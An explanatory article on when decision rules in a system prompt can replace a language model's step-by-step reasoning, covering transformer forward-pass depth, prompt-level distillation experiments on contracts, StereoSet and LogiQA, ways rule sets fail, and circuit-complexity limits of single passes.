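# When a prompt can replace step-by-step reasoning in a language model, and when it cannot

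## Background: prompts, forward passes and intermediate tokens

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, processing the text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The text it is given before it answers is the prompt. A developer who uses a model to do the same job many thousands of times, such as sorting contract clauses, usually keeps one part of the prompt, the system prompt, the same and changes only the clause that follows it. The model can answer immediately or write out some reasoning first. Reasoning often improves answers to hard questions, but it is slower and more expensive because the model has to generate the reasoning tokens again for every clause. It would therefore be useful to do the reasoning once, in advance, and put it into the system prompt as a set of rules. This works well for some tasks but seems not to work at all for others,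 and the way a model produces a single token explains much of the difference.

### One token at a time

Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and it represents each token of the text as a long list of numbers that the layers transform one after another. Each layer does two things at every position in the text. An attention step gathers information from earlier positions, and a feedforward step then reworks the result at that position alone. When the numbers for the last position reach the top of the stack, the model converts them into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one. Such a run from bottom to top is a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The software appends that token to the text and starts another pass on the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. Levy,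 Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the whole process in one line:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the prompt, M is one forward pass, and ⊕ means "append".

The developer fixes the number of layers when building the model, so each token goes through the same number of layers whether the question is about the capital of France or the product of two twenty-digit numbers. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attributed the poor results of language models on algorithmic tasks at least in part to this constraint. The limit is usually serial depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before, rather than the total amount of arithmetic, since each layer does an enormous amount of it in parallel. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque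 Serial Depth*, calculated that one forward pass of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, is at most 6,206 elementary operations deep at the longest text the model accepts. An elementary operation is something like a single addition or multiplication, and many of them go into summing long lists of numbers, so the figure is not a count of reasoning steps.

Information also moves only upward through the layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a layer can read, from earlier positions in the text, only what the layers below it produced there. Suppose layer 30 of a forty-layer model produces a subtotal of 86 at some position. Layers 31 to 40 can use that subtotal at the same position and all later ones, but layers 1 to 30 cannot. If the next step of the sum needs something that the network does in layer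 12, the model has to write "86" as a token. The token enters at the bottom in the next forward pass, and all forty layers can work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that in a standard transformer, written tokens are the only path from later layers back to earlier ones, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through them.

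Fan and colleagues tested small transformers that had no path from higher layers back to lower ones. They gave the models a list of 100 moves on a grid (forward, turn left, turn right) and asked for the final position. A transformer can track the current square and direction in its internal numbers, but each update moves that record up one layer, and the model eventually runs out of layers. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a modified network that feeds high-level results back to the bottom layer reached 100%. On toy programs with three variables, the standard transformer scored 34% with four layers and 47% with eight, while the modified one scored 99%. These models were tiny by present standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones would score. The same mechanism applies to large models, although they have more layers.

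Levy and colleagues compare a language model generating text to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person forgets everything that has happened since entering. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. That word may record the result of several mental calculations, but anything not written on the board is lost. Real systems also keep a key-value cache between passes, which stores internal results for earlier tokens. Levy and colleagues argue that the cache only saves computation, because without it the model would recompute identical results from the tokens.

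Some newer designs loosen the restriction. In a looped transformer, the tokens go through the same block of layers several times before any text comes out, so a result can re-enter the block without being written down (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*). OpenAI uses this technique in part of its Astra model. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* If that is right, one of the strongest recent models still has a bounded forward pass, though a somewhat deeper one than before. Some research designs go further and can carry a result from one pass to the next without a token. In one of them, the model's final internal state is fed back as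 input in place of a token, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth available without any written step then grows with the number of times this happens.

### Answering directly and answering in steps

Direct answering means giving the final answer with nothing before it. Intermediate tokens are tokens that the model writes between the question and the final answer and can use as input when generating later tokens. A chain of thought is a sequence of intermediate tokens that sets out reasoning in steps.

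In 2021 Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of a calculation in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. The training used sums of up to eight digits. Sufficiently large models learned the task with the scratchpad and had some success with nine and ten digits, while even the largest model tested, with a billion parameters, failed to learn it without one. The scratchpad also raised a much bigger model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1% after it had seen four examples. The one exception was a test on real Python programs, with only 374 of them to learn from. The model that wrote out its steps got 5% of the results right and the one that answered directly got 10%, presumably because writing out a step doesn't help if the model hasn't learned to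 get that step right.

A year later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that eight worked examples in the prompt were enough for large models to do this without special training. One problem concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered directly and 9 when the examples showed it how to write out the steps. On a benchmark of such word problems, writing out the steps more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. On single-step problems the gain was tiny or negative, as one would expect if the written steps make up for missing depth. Two controls also fit this explanation. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra forward passes but no intermediate results to use, it did about as well as with direct answering. Putting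 the reasoning after the answer brought no gain either.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought, arguing that a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse, while a chain of thought only lists them in order. But both consist of intermediate tokens, and both get around the model's fixed number of layers in the same way.

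In 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, by rewarding correct final answers while placing few constraints on the reasoning itself. Many of these models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes a separate reasoning trace before its response. With this mode off, the response itself may still contain reasoning steps, so anyone who wants to know how well a model does without them has to check the response.

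When a model writes out steps, that is only weak evidence that it needed to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to reason in writing from the propensity to do so. On some tasks the model fails without a chain of thought, and on others it tends to write one even though it could succeed without it. For example, a model may write a page of reasoning about a clause that it would have labelled correctly at once. The number of written steps also doesn't measure the number required. Levy and colleagues describe a procedure that computes a series of numbers two at a time but writes down only every second one, so a reader of the output would count half the steps. A long reasoning trace therefore doesn't establish whether a prompt could have replaced it.

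### A clause and a product

*Prompt-Level Distillation* (Badhe and Shah, 2026) uses a collection of confidentiality agreements. The model has to say whether a claim about an agreement follows from the text, contradicts it, or is not mentioned in it. One claim is that the party receiving the information may keep copies. The system prompt gives three conditions for labelling this claim. The claim follows if the text expressly lets the recipient keep copies for purposes such as archiving, legal compliance or backup. The text contradicts the claim if it forbids keeping anything, or demands the return or destruction of all copies without exception. The label is "not mentioned" if the text is silent, or if it asks for the return of the material only on request and without strong wording against keeping any.

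Each of these is a decision rule, an instruction that ties an answer to a condition the model can check in the input. Working them out took reasoning. It is far from obvious that a duty to return documents on request leaves the question of copies open, and Badhe and Shah got the first drafts of such rules by having a larger model reason through labelled examples in thinking mode. That reasoning does not depend on which agreement comes next. It is precomputation, work done before a particular question arrives and stored for later use. When a new agreement comes in, the model has to find the relevant wording and match it to one of three descriptions.

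The rule for multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is no longer than the one about copies: multiply every digit of the first number by every digit of the second, shift each result to its proper column, and add up the columns, carrying as you go. Even with this rule in the system prompt, the model still has to do 400 single-digit multiplications and then a long addition in which a carry from one column can change the next. The intermediate results all depend on the two numbers, so they could not have been put in the prompt beforehand. A lookup table of the products of all pairs of twenty-digit numbers would have about 8 × 10³⁹ entries. A table can in principle replace any computation on inputs of limited length, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such lookup tables from their measure of depth because of their size.

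The two rules are about equally short, but the tasks differ in how much work remains once the model has both the rule and the case. Only a comparison or two remains for the clause, while nearly all the work remains for the product.

The contrast between finding a clause and computing a product is not always clear. Finding the relevant wording in a long agreement also takes computation, and some clauses refer to definitions that refer to other clauses. Conversely, a model can give the product of 7 and 8 without intermediate steps. Nye and colleagues noted that GPT-3, released in 2020, could add numbers of up to three digits after seeing a few examples but struggled with longer ones, so whether a model can do a task directly can depend on the size of the case. The size at which a model starts to struggle will be different for a stronger model. A developer therefore needs to know which tasks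 their model can do directly, at the sizes that will come up in practice. The more ambitious question is whether a cleverer or longer set of rules can let a model answer directly on a task that would otherwise need intermediate steps.

Badhe and Shah warn that their method may fall short on tasks that need computation at run time, such as complex arithmetic and symbolic proofs, because the reasoning is hard to summarize concisely and the model has to generate intermediate tokens. The warning is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because in all three benchmarks the model chooses among given answers. They also treat two different difficulties as one. Long multiplication is easy to summarize, and the difficulty is in carrying out a procedure that the model already has. A proof can also be hard to find, even when checking that each line follows from the ones before is routine. For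 many theorems, nobody has a short recipe for finding the lines, so the author of a prompt has none to include.

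## Extracting decision rules from worked reasoning

Nobody had written down a recipe for the clause about keeping copies, but one was implicit in several hundred agreements that annotators had already labelled. Badhe and Shah call their method of extracting such recipes from labelled examples Prompt-Level Distillation. In ordinary distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In Prompt-Level Distillation, the teacher writes rules and the developer puts them in the student's system prompt, without training the student.

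The teacher was Google's Gemini 3 Flash with thinking mode on. The more capable Gemini 3 Pro did the later editing. The students included Gemma-3 4B (four billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion).

### From labelled examples to a system prompt

The teacher receives one labelled example at a time. For the confidentiality agreements, that means the text, a claim about it and the correct label. The teacher explains why the label is right, then turns the explanation into a rule that would also work for similar agreements. Badhe and Shah require the rule to be a yes-or-no check that a very small model can carry out, so the teacher must name something to look for, such as a particular word, and avoid phrases like "Think about the context". Because the teacher already has the label, it never has to solve the problem. This avoids a lot of wrong reasoning, but the teacher will also justify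 labels that the annotators got wrong.

The 7,191 training examples produce many rules, a lot of them near-duplicates. To group them, the method first uses an embedding model to convert each rule into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for rules with similar meanings. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm from 1996, then finds dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance. A rule belongs to the core of a cluster if at least six rules, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.4 (the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists). Neighbouring cores merge and take in the rules at their edges. The method discards the remaining rules, which DBSCAN marks as noise. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrites each cluster as a single instruction with a heading such as "Reverse Engineering".

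DBSCAN found 17 clusters among the contract rules, probably because the agreements come from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a dataset that pairs each of 607 agreements with the same 17 claims. The test set pairs those claims with 123 agreements that are not in the training set. Koreeda and Manning point out that one could also build a separate classifier for each claim. A fixed prompt can handle 17 recurring questions much more easily than whatever a client might ask about a contract, and it would have no rule for an eighteenth claim.

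The merged rules still contain errors, so the student tests them by labelling the training examples with the rules in its prompt. Gemini 3 Pro then gets a sample of the cases in which the student followed a rule and still gave the wrong label. It also gets some correctly labelled cases, because otherwise fixing a rule for one contract can easily break it for others. Gemini rewrites the rules, and the cycle repeats until the error rate on a separate validation set settles, which took two rounds for the contracts.

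One of the 17 claims is that the recipient may not reverse engineer the other party's product. The first merged rule for it was a keyword search. If the agreement contained words like "decompile" or "disassemble", the claim followed, and otherwise the label was "not mentioned". This rule fails on an agreement that permits reverse engineering, because the same words appear there. Under the repaired rule, the claim follows only if the text prohibits reverse engineering "without providing an exception that allows the act". The label is "contradiction" if the text permits it under certain conditions, and "not mentioned" if the keywords are absent, "even if the contract prohibits 'unauthorized use' or 'copying'".

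A model can check this in one reading, without a long chain of intermediate results. As with the rule about copies, it only has to find a few words and see whether they belong to a prohibition or a permission. A lawyer would need some thought to decide whether a general ban on copying also rules out reverse engineering, but the rule already settles that.

Exceptions are the hardest part of such a check, because the permission may be far from the ban. Koreeda and Manning found that 7% of agreement-claim pairs involved a general condition with an exception elsewhere in the agreement, sometimes pages away. The model they analysed got every case wrong when such an exception occurred with the less common label for that claim. There were few such cases and the model dates from 2021, so the result mainly indicates where to look for errors.

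Finally, the developer puts all the rules in the system prompt (4,630 tokens for the contracts), and the student labels new agreements.

### What the rules achieved

Badhe and Shah tested the method on two more benchmarks. In StereoSet, the model reads a sentence with a blank and decides whether it concerns gender, race, profession or religion. LogiQA consists of questions from logic exams. The table shows scores without and with the rules. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per label, then averages these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

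| Benchmark | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral Small 3.1 | Gemini 3 Flash (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (macro-F1) | 0.57 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Contract-NLI (macro-F1) | 0.67 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.86 |
| LogiQA (accuracy) | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.80 → 0.84 |

The largest gain, on StereoSet, probably has the least to do with reasoning. The learned rule is to find the noun next to the blank and put it in one of four categories. A country or nationality counts as race, and a caste counts as religion. These are conventions of the dataset that a model could not work out by thinking longer. Five randomly chosen examples in the prompt were enough to raise Gemma's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026), in *ContraPrompt*, found something similar when they extracted rules by comparing a model's failed and successful attempts at the same question.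 Some of their rules only corrected the format, for example by dropping "The answer is", because the scoring penalized every extra word. They kept these rules but warn against confusing them with changes in reasoning.

On the contracts, Gemma scored 0.83 with the rules, while its teacher scored 0.77 without them. The teacher also improved when given the rules, so they contain something it did not supply by itself when reading a new agreement. That information probably came from the labels. For example, whether a duty to return documents on request leaves the question of copies open is partly a legal question and partly a decision the annotators made. The score doesn't separate the two, but this may not matter to a developer with a fixed labelling policy, whose prompt has to contain both anyway. Most of Gemma's gain came from the clustering, which brought it to 0.81, and the repairs added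 the rest. Fine-tuning Gemma on the teacher's reasoning traces, the more usual form of distillation, reached only 0.76.

The rules helped little on LogiQA, the benchmark that most needs reasoning about the particular case. Gemma's three-point gain is about 20 of the 651 test questions, and the sampling error on a single score is nearly two points. Mistral didn't improve at all. Even a correct general rule about conditional statements may leave the model to find the premises in a new question and combine them.

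According to the abstract, the method lets these compact models "match frontier performance". The results arguably support this on StereoSet, and on the contracts if the teacher isn't given the rules. The claim is wrong for LogiQA, where Gemma scores 0.70 and the teacher scores 0.80. That 10-point gap grows to 14 when the teacher also gets rules. Mistral is 24 points behind the teacher without rules.

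A more serious problem is that Badhe and Shah never compare the rules with a student's own chain of thought. They present the method as a way to get the accuracy of chain-of-thought reasoning at the speed of a direct answer, but for the students they compare it only with a plain question, five examples, fine-tuning, and TextGrad, which improves prompts automatically. If Gemma wrote out its reasoning, it might score 0.70 on LogiQA or it might score 0.80, and those scores would lead to very different conclusions about what the rules replaced. Badhe and Shah also don't report the length of the students' answers, so it is uncertain how direct those answers were. They report that Gemma was 80 times faster than Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini 3 Flash is a much larger model, so part of that difference would remain with any prompt.

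### Advice from cases where thinking helped

*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) compares student models with their own reasoning. It uses four small open models with a thinking mode, two from the Qwen3 family and two from the Gemma 4 family. The four tasks are writing a program, predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given result, and predicting whether a program will stop with an error and, if so, which one.

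Faisal and colleagues first ran each student on the same examples in both modes and kept the cases in which thinking changed a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. A larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, read both answers and the reasoning trace of each case, together with the correct answer. It diagnosed why thinking had helped or hurt and suggested an instruction. In one case, a program compared each element of its input with zero. The input was a piece of text, and Python raises a TypeError when a program compares text with a number. The student had noticed this only in thinking mode, and the suggestion was to check every operation for compatible types before deciding that the program runs. GPT-5.4 then condensed the suggestions into three candidate prompts, and the one that did best on a validation set went on to the test. The winning prompts were on average only 56 tokens longer than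 the originals. (GEPA, a prompt optimizer that Faisal and colleagues ran for comparison, added about 700 tokens for the same average accuracy.)

With thinking off, the advice improved 15 of the 16 combinations of student and task, by 3.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was on predicting errors, where Qwen3-4B went from 44.7% to 56.2%. The students also wrote 56% fewer tokens than in thinking mode. The remaining accuracy gap depended heavily on the model family. The Gemma students came within 1.3 points of full thinking on average, while the Qwen students remained 16.8 points behind. Qwen's thinking mode is also much more verbose, so turning it off could save more tokens but also lose more accuracy.

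However, these students were not answering directly, because their responses often still contained working with thinking mode off. In 86 of 96 test sets, a student's responses were longer with advice than without it. One of the prompts for predicting errors includes the instruction "trace execution on the concrete runtime values step by step". Of the 80 prompts that Faisal and colleagues selected, 56% included an instruction to keep track of the program's state, and 48% included one to work through concrete examples. When a student correctly predicted a TypeError on a new input, its response was 246 tokens long, against 312 in thinking mode, although the answer is a single word. The study found that a short piece of advice can lead a model to write fewer and better chosen steps, but it is weak evidence that the steps could have been left out.

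Faisal and colleagues also limited the thinking trace so that thinking mode used about as many tokens as the responses with advice. The advice gave higher accuracy in five of six comparisons. Such a limit may cut off a trace before it makes any progress, so a model trained to think briefly might do better than these figures suggest.

On predicting a program's output, the average gain was only 0.8 points. Faisal and colleagues note that the students were already fairly good at this, scoring 72% to 90%. But Qwen3-4B, which got 28% of the answers wrong, the most of any student, did not gain anything either. A more specific explanation is that the students can already trace a program but lack the value of each variable after each line, which depends on the input just as the intermediate results of a long multiplication do. By contrast, a model can often predict an error by checking a type to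 find the first operation that will fail, without following the rest of the program. The experiment was not designed to separate this explanation from the one about high starting scores, but the pattern is what one would expect if advice helps a model choose steps and does little to help it carry them out.

It isn't entirely clear how much the reasoning traces contributed to the advice. When Faisal and colleagues repeated the procedure without showing the traces to the teacher, the resulting prompts were 2.9 points worse on average. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, got a mixed result with agents, which are models that carry out a task over many turns by using tools. They had a coding agent extract rules from records of earlier attempts. Including the reasoning in the records raised the share of tasks solved from 41% to 46% for customer service in a shop, but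 lowered it from 56% to 46% for editing spreadsheets. They extracted each set of rules only once, so part of this may be chance. Agents could also plausibly do without the traces because the record of a failed attempt already contains the tool's error message or the unchanged spreadsheet, while a wrong guess about a program's output comes with no such explanation.

Concept Distillation, an earlier method from Microsoft, starts only from the weak model's mistakes. Boateng, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Distillation from Strong to Weak Models via Hypotheses-to-Theories Prompting*, collected questions that a weak model got wrong. GPT-4o listed reasons for each failure and general "concepts" that would prevent it, then removed duplicates. As an optional last check, the weak model tried similar questions with a concept in its prompt, and the recommended threshold for keeping the concept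 was 80% correct. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) improved from 48% to 82% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and Mistral-7B improved from 41% to 67% on arithmetic word problems.

Boateng and colleagues do compare their prompts with a chain of thought, which did better in both of these cases, at 91% for Phi-3-mini and 72% for Mistral-7B. The concepts did better in most other cases, but some of those comparisons look odd. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the programming problems with a basic prompt and only 45% with a chain of thought, which suggests that something was wrong with the chain-of-thought baseline, perhaps the format of the answers. The concepts are very general. The examples for programming include addressing edge cases and emphasizing the importance of accuracy. Unlike the contract rules, these reminders don't tie a condition in the input to an answer.

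### How rule sets go wrong

Rules conflict when the teacher writes them from single examples. Badhe and Shah list several such pairs. In one, an agreement demands the return of all information and names no exceptions. Under one rule, this contradicts the claim that the recipient may keep some of it, while under the other, the agreement doesn't mention the matter. The teacher derived each rule from a correct explanation of an annotator's label. The teacher may have missed a difference between the two agreements, in which case a better rule can resolve the conflict. But if the annotators were inconsistent, no rule will fit both labels.

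The repairs do not necessarily lead to a single answer. Badhe and Shah print two versions of the finished rule about keeping copies. If an agreement requires all copies to be returned on request, without exceptions, but does not separately ban keeping any, the label is "not mentioned" under one version and "contradiction" under the other, perhaps because the versions come from separate rounds or students. Anyone who uses such a rule for real contracts should have a lawyer decide this point. A reader can at least see the disagreement in the written rules, whereas it would be hidden in the weights of a fine-tuned model.

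Rare cases tend to get lost when rules are merged. Opposite rules about the same subject use nearly the same words, so they usually end up in the same cluster. Badhe and Shah found that the merging model then often dropped the rules for less common labels. Their first merged rule about copies had no condition for "not mentioned". DBSCAN also discards any rule with too few neighbours, whether or not it is correct. Repeated rewriting can do even more damage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a model that kept notes on how to operate everyday apps and rewrote them in full after each task. In one step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues propose storing each lesson as a separate entry and having ordinary code add or update entries one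 by one, so that no model rewrites the whole set.

Some rules are missed because the examples contain no evidence of them. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), Singh, Gautam and colleagues describe customers who had lost phone service for two reasons, a setting on the phone and an unpaid bill. In 50 recorded attempts at telecom tasks, the agent never made a payment. A teacher that reads one attempt at a time is unlikely to notice this, but their coding agent counted the actions across all the records and wrote a rule about bills. The method still can't discover a solution that requires something for which the records contain no clue. The results also depend partly on luck. The scores of three rule sets extracted from the same telecom records had a standard deviation of eight points, so it would be unwise to judge the method, or the task, by a single set.

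Keeping every rare case makes the prompt longer, which can lower the score. With a stricter distance of 0.2, DBSCAN split the contract rules into 27 clusters. The prompt grew from 4,630 to 6,449 tokens, and the score of Gemini 2 Flash, another student, fell from 83% to 79%. Allowing clusters of three rules also lengthened the prompt and lowered the score by two points. More training data did not make the prompt much longer. The number of clusters levelled off at 18, as expected with only 17 claims to cover, while the score rose from 77% to 83%. On a task with an open-ended range of questions, the number of clusters might keep growing.

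Rishav and colleagues attribute the harm from long rule sets to irrelevant instructions. They attach each group of rules to a condition that software can check in the input, such as whether a question asks for a yes or no answer, and send only the rules that apply. This would be especially easy for the contracts, because the developer knows which of the 17 claims is coming and could send one rule of perhaps 270 tokens instead of all of them. Rules can also hurt the performance of a model that already does well. Qwen3.6-27B solved 60% of the customer service tasks without extracted rules and 56% with them, a difference of only about five runs out of 120.

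Finally, a rule set that works for one model may not work for another. In the study by Faisal and colleagues, prompts improved the model they came from by 3.5 points on average and other models by 1.3. On predicting inputs and outputs, a prompt from another model lowered the average score slightly. Advice from the larger of the two Gemma models raised the smaller one's score by 4.2 points, but advice from the smaller model lowered the larger one's score by 2.4. The very general reminders of Concept Distillation seem to transfer better. Those written for GPT-3.5 helped all five other models that Boateng and colleagues tried, although Mixtral gained only a third as much as it did from its own reminders.

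Faisal and colleagues found that advice transfers better between models that make different mistakes. A prompt extracted from one model and given to another corrected 47% of the errors that only the receiving model made, but only 21% of those that both models made. The shared errors are probably on harder questions, and a prompt extracted from a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to help another model do so. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore retest the old rules, and may have to extract new ones.

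## What a single forward pass can compute

When a test fails, the developer still doesn't know whether the model needs intermediate tokens or only a better prompt. The structure of the task can help decide this, because serial depth usually limits a direct answer, not the total amount of work. Computer scientists measure both by describing the computation as a circuit.

### Circuits, depth and size

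A circuit takes in bits (zeros and ones) and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. No wire leads back to an earlier gate. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes even with unlimited hardware.

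A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each length n, and look at how size and depth grow with n. They nearly always require the size to be polynomial, meaning it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Without this limit, a shallow circuit could store the answer to every possible input.

Four classes of problems matter here. AC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates. NC1 allows depth to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, but limits AND and OR gates to two inputs each. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in polynomial time. Each class contains the one before it.

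### Placing tasks by hand

Addition can be done in parallel, although at school we work from right to left and carry as we go. A column creates a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, and passes on any carry it receives if they add up to exactly 9. So a column receives a carry if some column to its right creates one and every column in between passes it on. In 2,748 + 1,256, the ones (8 + 6) create a carry, and the tens (4 + 5) and hundreds (7 + 2) pass it on, so the thousands column gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the sum is 4,004. A circuit can check this condition for every column at the same time, however long the numbers are. The check is an OR over several ANDs, so addition is in AC0.

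Multiplication also requires adding many rows at once, which requires a circuit to count. Suppose a circuit must determine whether the number of ones in 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 is odd. Majority gates with some extra constant inputs can test in parallel whether there are at least one, at least two, at least three ones, and so on. Here there are at least three ones but not at least four, so there are exactly three, which is odd. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) lists multiplication, division and sorting among the problems in TC0. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, which involves 400 single-digit multiplications, therefore requires many operations but little depth, and the theory does not rule out a transformer finding the product in one pass.

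Evaluating a nested formula is harder. In ((true OR false) AND (NOT false)) OR (false AND true), the innermost brackets give true, true and false. The next round evaluates true AND true to true, and the last evaluates true OR false to true. A formula with n parts takes about log n rounds if the nesting is balanced, and a lopsided formula can be rebalanced. Evaluating such formulas is in NC1.

Another task in NC1 is tracking five cups while someone rearranges them. The order of the moves matters, so counting them is not enough. If you swap the first two cups and then the second and third, the cup that started on the left ends up third. If you make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends up second. But you can combine any two neighbouring moves into one, so each round of pairing halves the list. A thousand moves take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

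Both tasks are complete for NC1, meaning they are in NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into either one. If TC0 circuits could solve either task at every length, they could solve everything in NC1. The completeness result for the cups is Barrington's theorem from the 1980s, which Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) use in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*.

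Deriving facts from if-then rules is P-complete. Suppose an order is large and the customer is new. Large orders need approval. An order that needs approval and comes from a new customer goes to the credit team. A large order that goes to the credit team ships late. In the first round of applying the rules, we can derive only that the order needs approval. In the second we derive that it goes to the credit team, and in the third that it ships late. With n rules there can be n rounds. If each rule had only one condition, neighbouring rules would combine like the moves of the cups ("if A then B" and "if B then C" give "if A then C"), and the number of rounds would again be about log n. With two conditions per rule, nobody knows a shortcut that works in general.

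The decision rules for the confidentiality agreements all refer to the wording of the agreement, so the model never has to apply one rule before it can check another. A prompt is riskier when some rules depend on the outcome of others, and the length of the longest chain of such dependencies is a better warning sign than the number of rules. A fixed set of rules has a longest chain of fixed length, so completeness for P matters only when the rules are supplied with each case, for example because each customer has a different contract.

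### Why direct answers stay within TC0

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what theorists have proved about transformers and circuits. The usual proof is to convert the transformer into a circuit piece by piece. In an attention step, each position computes a score for every position it can read, converts the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average. A constant-depth circuit can do this and the feedforward step, although it needs majority gates to average n numbers. The circuits for the layers are then stacked. The number of layers doesn't change with the length of the input, so the stack has constant depth, and one forward pass is in TC0.

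The argument assumes that the model stores each number with about log n bits, which is enough to count positions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the precision stays constant while the input grows, a single pass can only solve problems in AC0. Such a model could still add integers of any length, but it could not tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. It also could not multiply integers of every length, because a circuit that multiplies can be used to count. Real models use 16 or even 8 bits per number, but they also have a maximum input length, so it isn't obvious which assumption describes them better.

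*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with filler symbols after the input, which give the model more room for parallel work. With this filler, transformers with constant precision can solve exactly the problems in AC0, and those with growing precision can solve exactly the problems in TC0. This holds regardless of the model's width and for both common mathematical versions of attention. Filler makes the circuit wider but not deeper, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that replacing reasoning with a row of dots did little to help their models. Repeating a block of layers does add depth, so a transformer that does this about log n times can solve everything in NC1, and more.

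| Class | Circuits | Example | Can one pass do it at every length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth; AND, OR, NOT | adding two integers | in principle, yes |
| TC0 | constant depth; also majority | multiplying, dividing, sorting | in principle, yes, if precision grows with length |
| NC1 | depth about log n | nested formulas, five cups | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| P | depth limited only by polynomial size | facts from if-then rules | no, if TC0 ≠ P |

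Researchers have proved that a single pass stays within TC0 and that AC0 is smaller than TC0. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even P, though most theorists are confident that it is smaller than both. The entry for P is safer than the one for NC1, because if TC0 is smaller than NC1 it must also be smaller than P, while the reverse doesn't follow.

A more practical problem is that the classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. The number of rounds needed to track the cups grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so twenty rounds are enough for a million moves, and large models have dozens of layers. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, show how to build transformers that solve tasks of this kind directly up to any chosen length, with a number of layers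 that grows only with the logarithm of that length. A large model could conceivably track the cups in one pass on every input it will ever receive, even if TC0 ≠ NC1. It would run out of layers much sooner on a chain of if-then rules, where the number of rounds can grow as fast as the number of rules. Developers therefore learn more from the number of rounds a task needs at realistic input sizes than from the task's class.

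### What intermediate tokens add

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares direct answers with written steps for evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime, so each number is a single token and the difficulty comes from the problem's structure rather than from long numbers. If TC0 ≠ NC1, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial width, there is a problem size at which direct answering fails. A transformer of constant size can write out correct step-by-step solutions for problems of any size, and five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations.

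The model can exceed the limit of a single forward pass because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. At each step it only needs to simplify one part of the expression and copy the rest, which takes little depth. Feng and colleagues describe the result as a circuit whose "effective depth" is proportional to the length of the written solution.

Their impossibility result shows that direct answering fails on at least one input, but not how often it fails. He and colleagues proved a stronger result for the 60 arrangements of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce. If a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 holds, a single pass on long random lists of moves is right barely more often than a random guess, which is right one time in 60. The same is true for any fixed number of passes, so a chain of thought doesn't help if its length stays fixed as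 the list grows.

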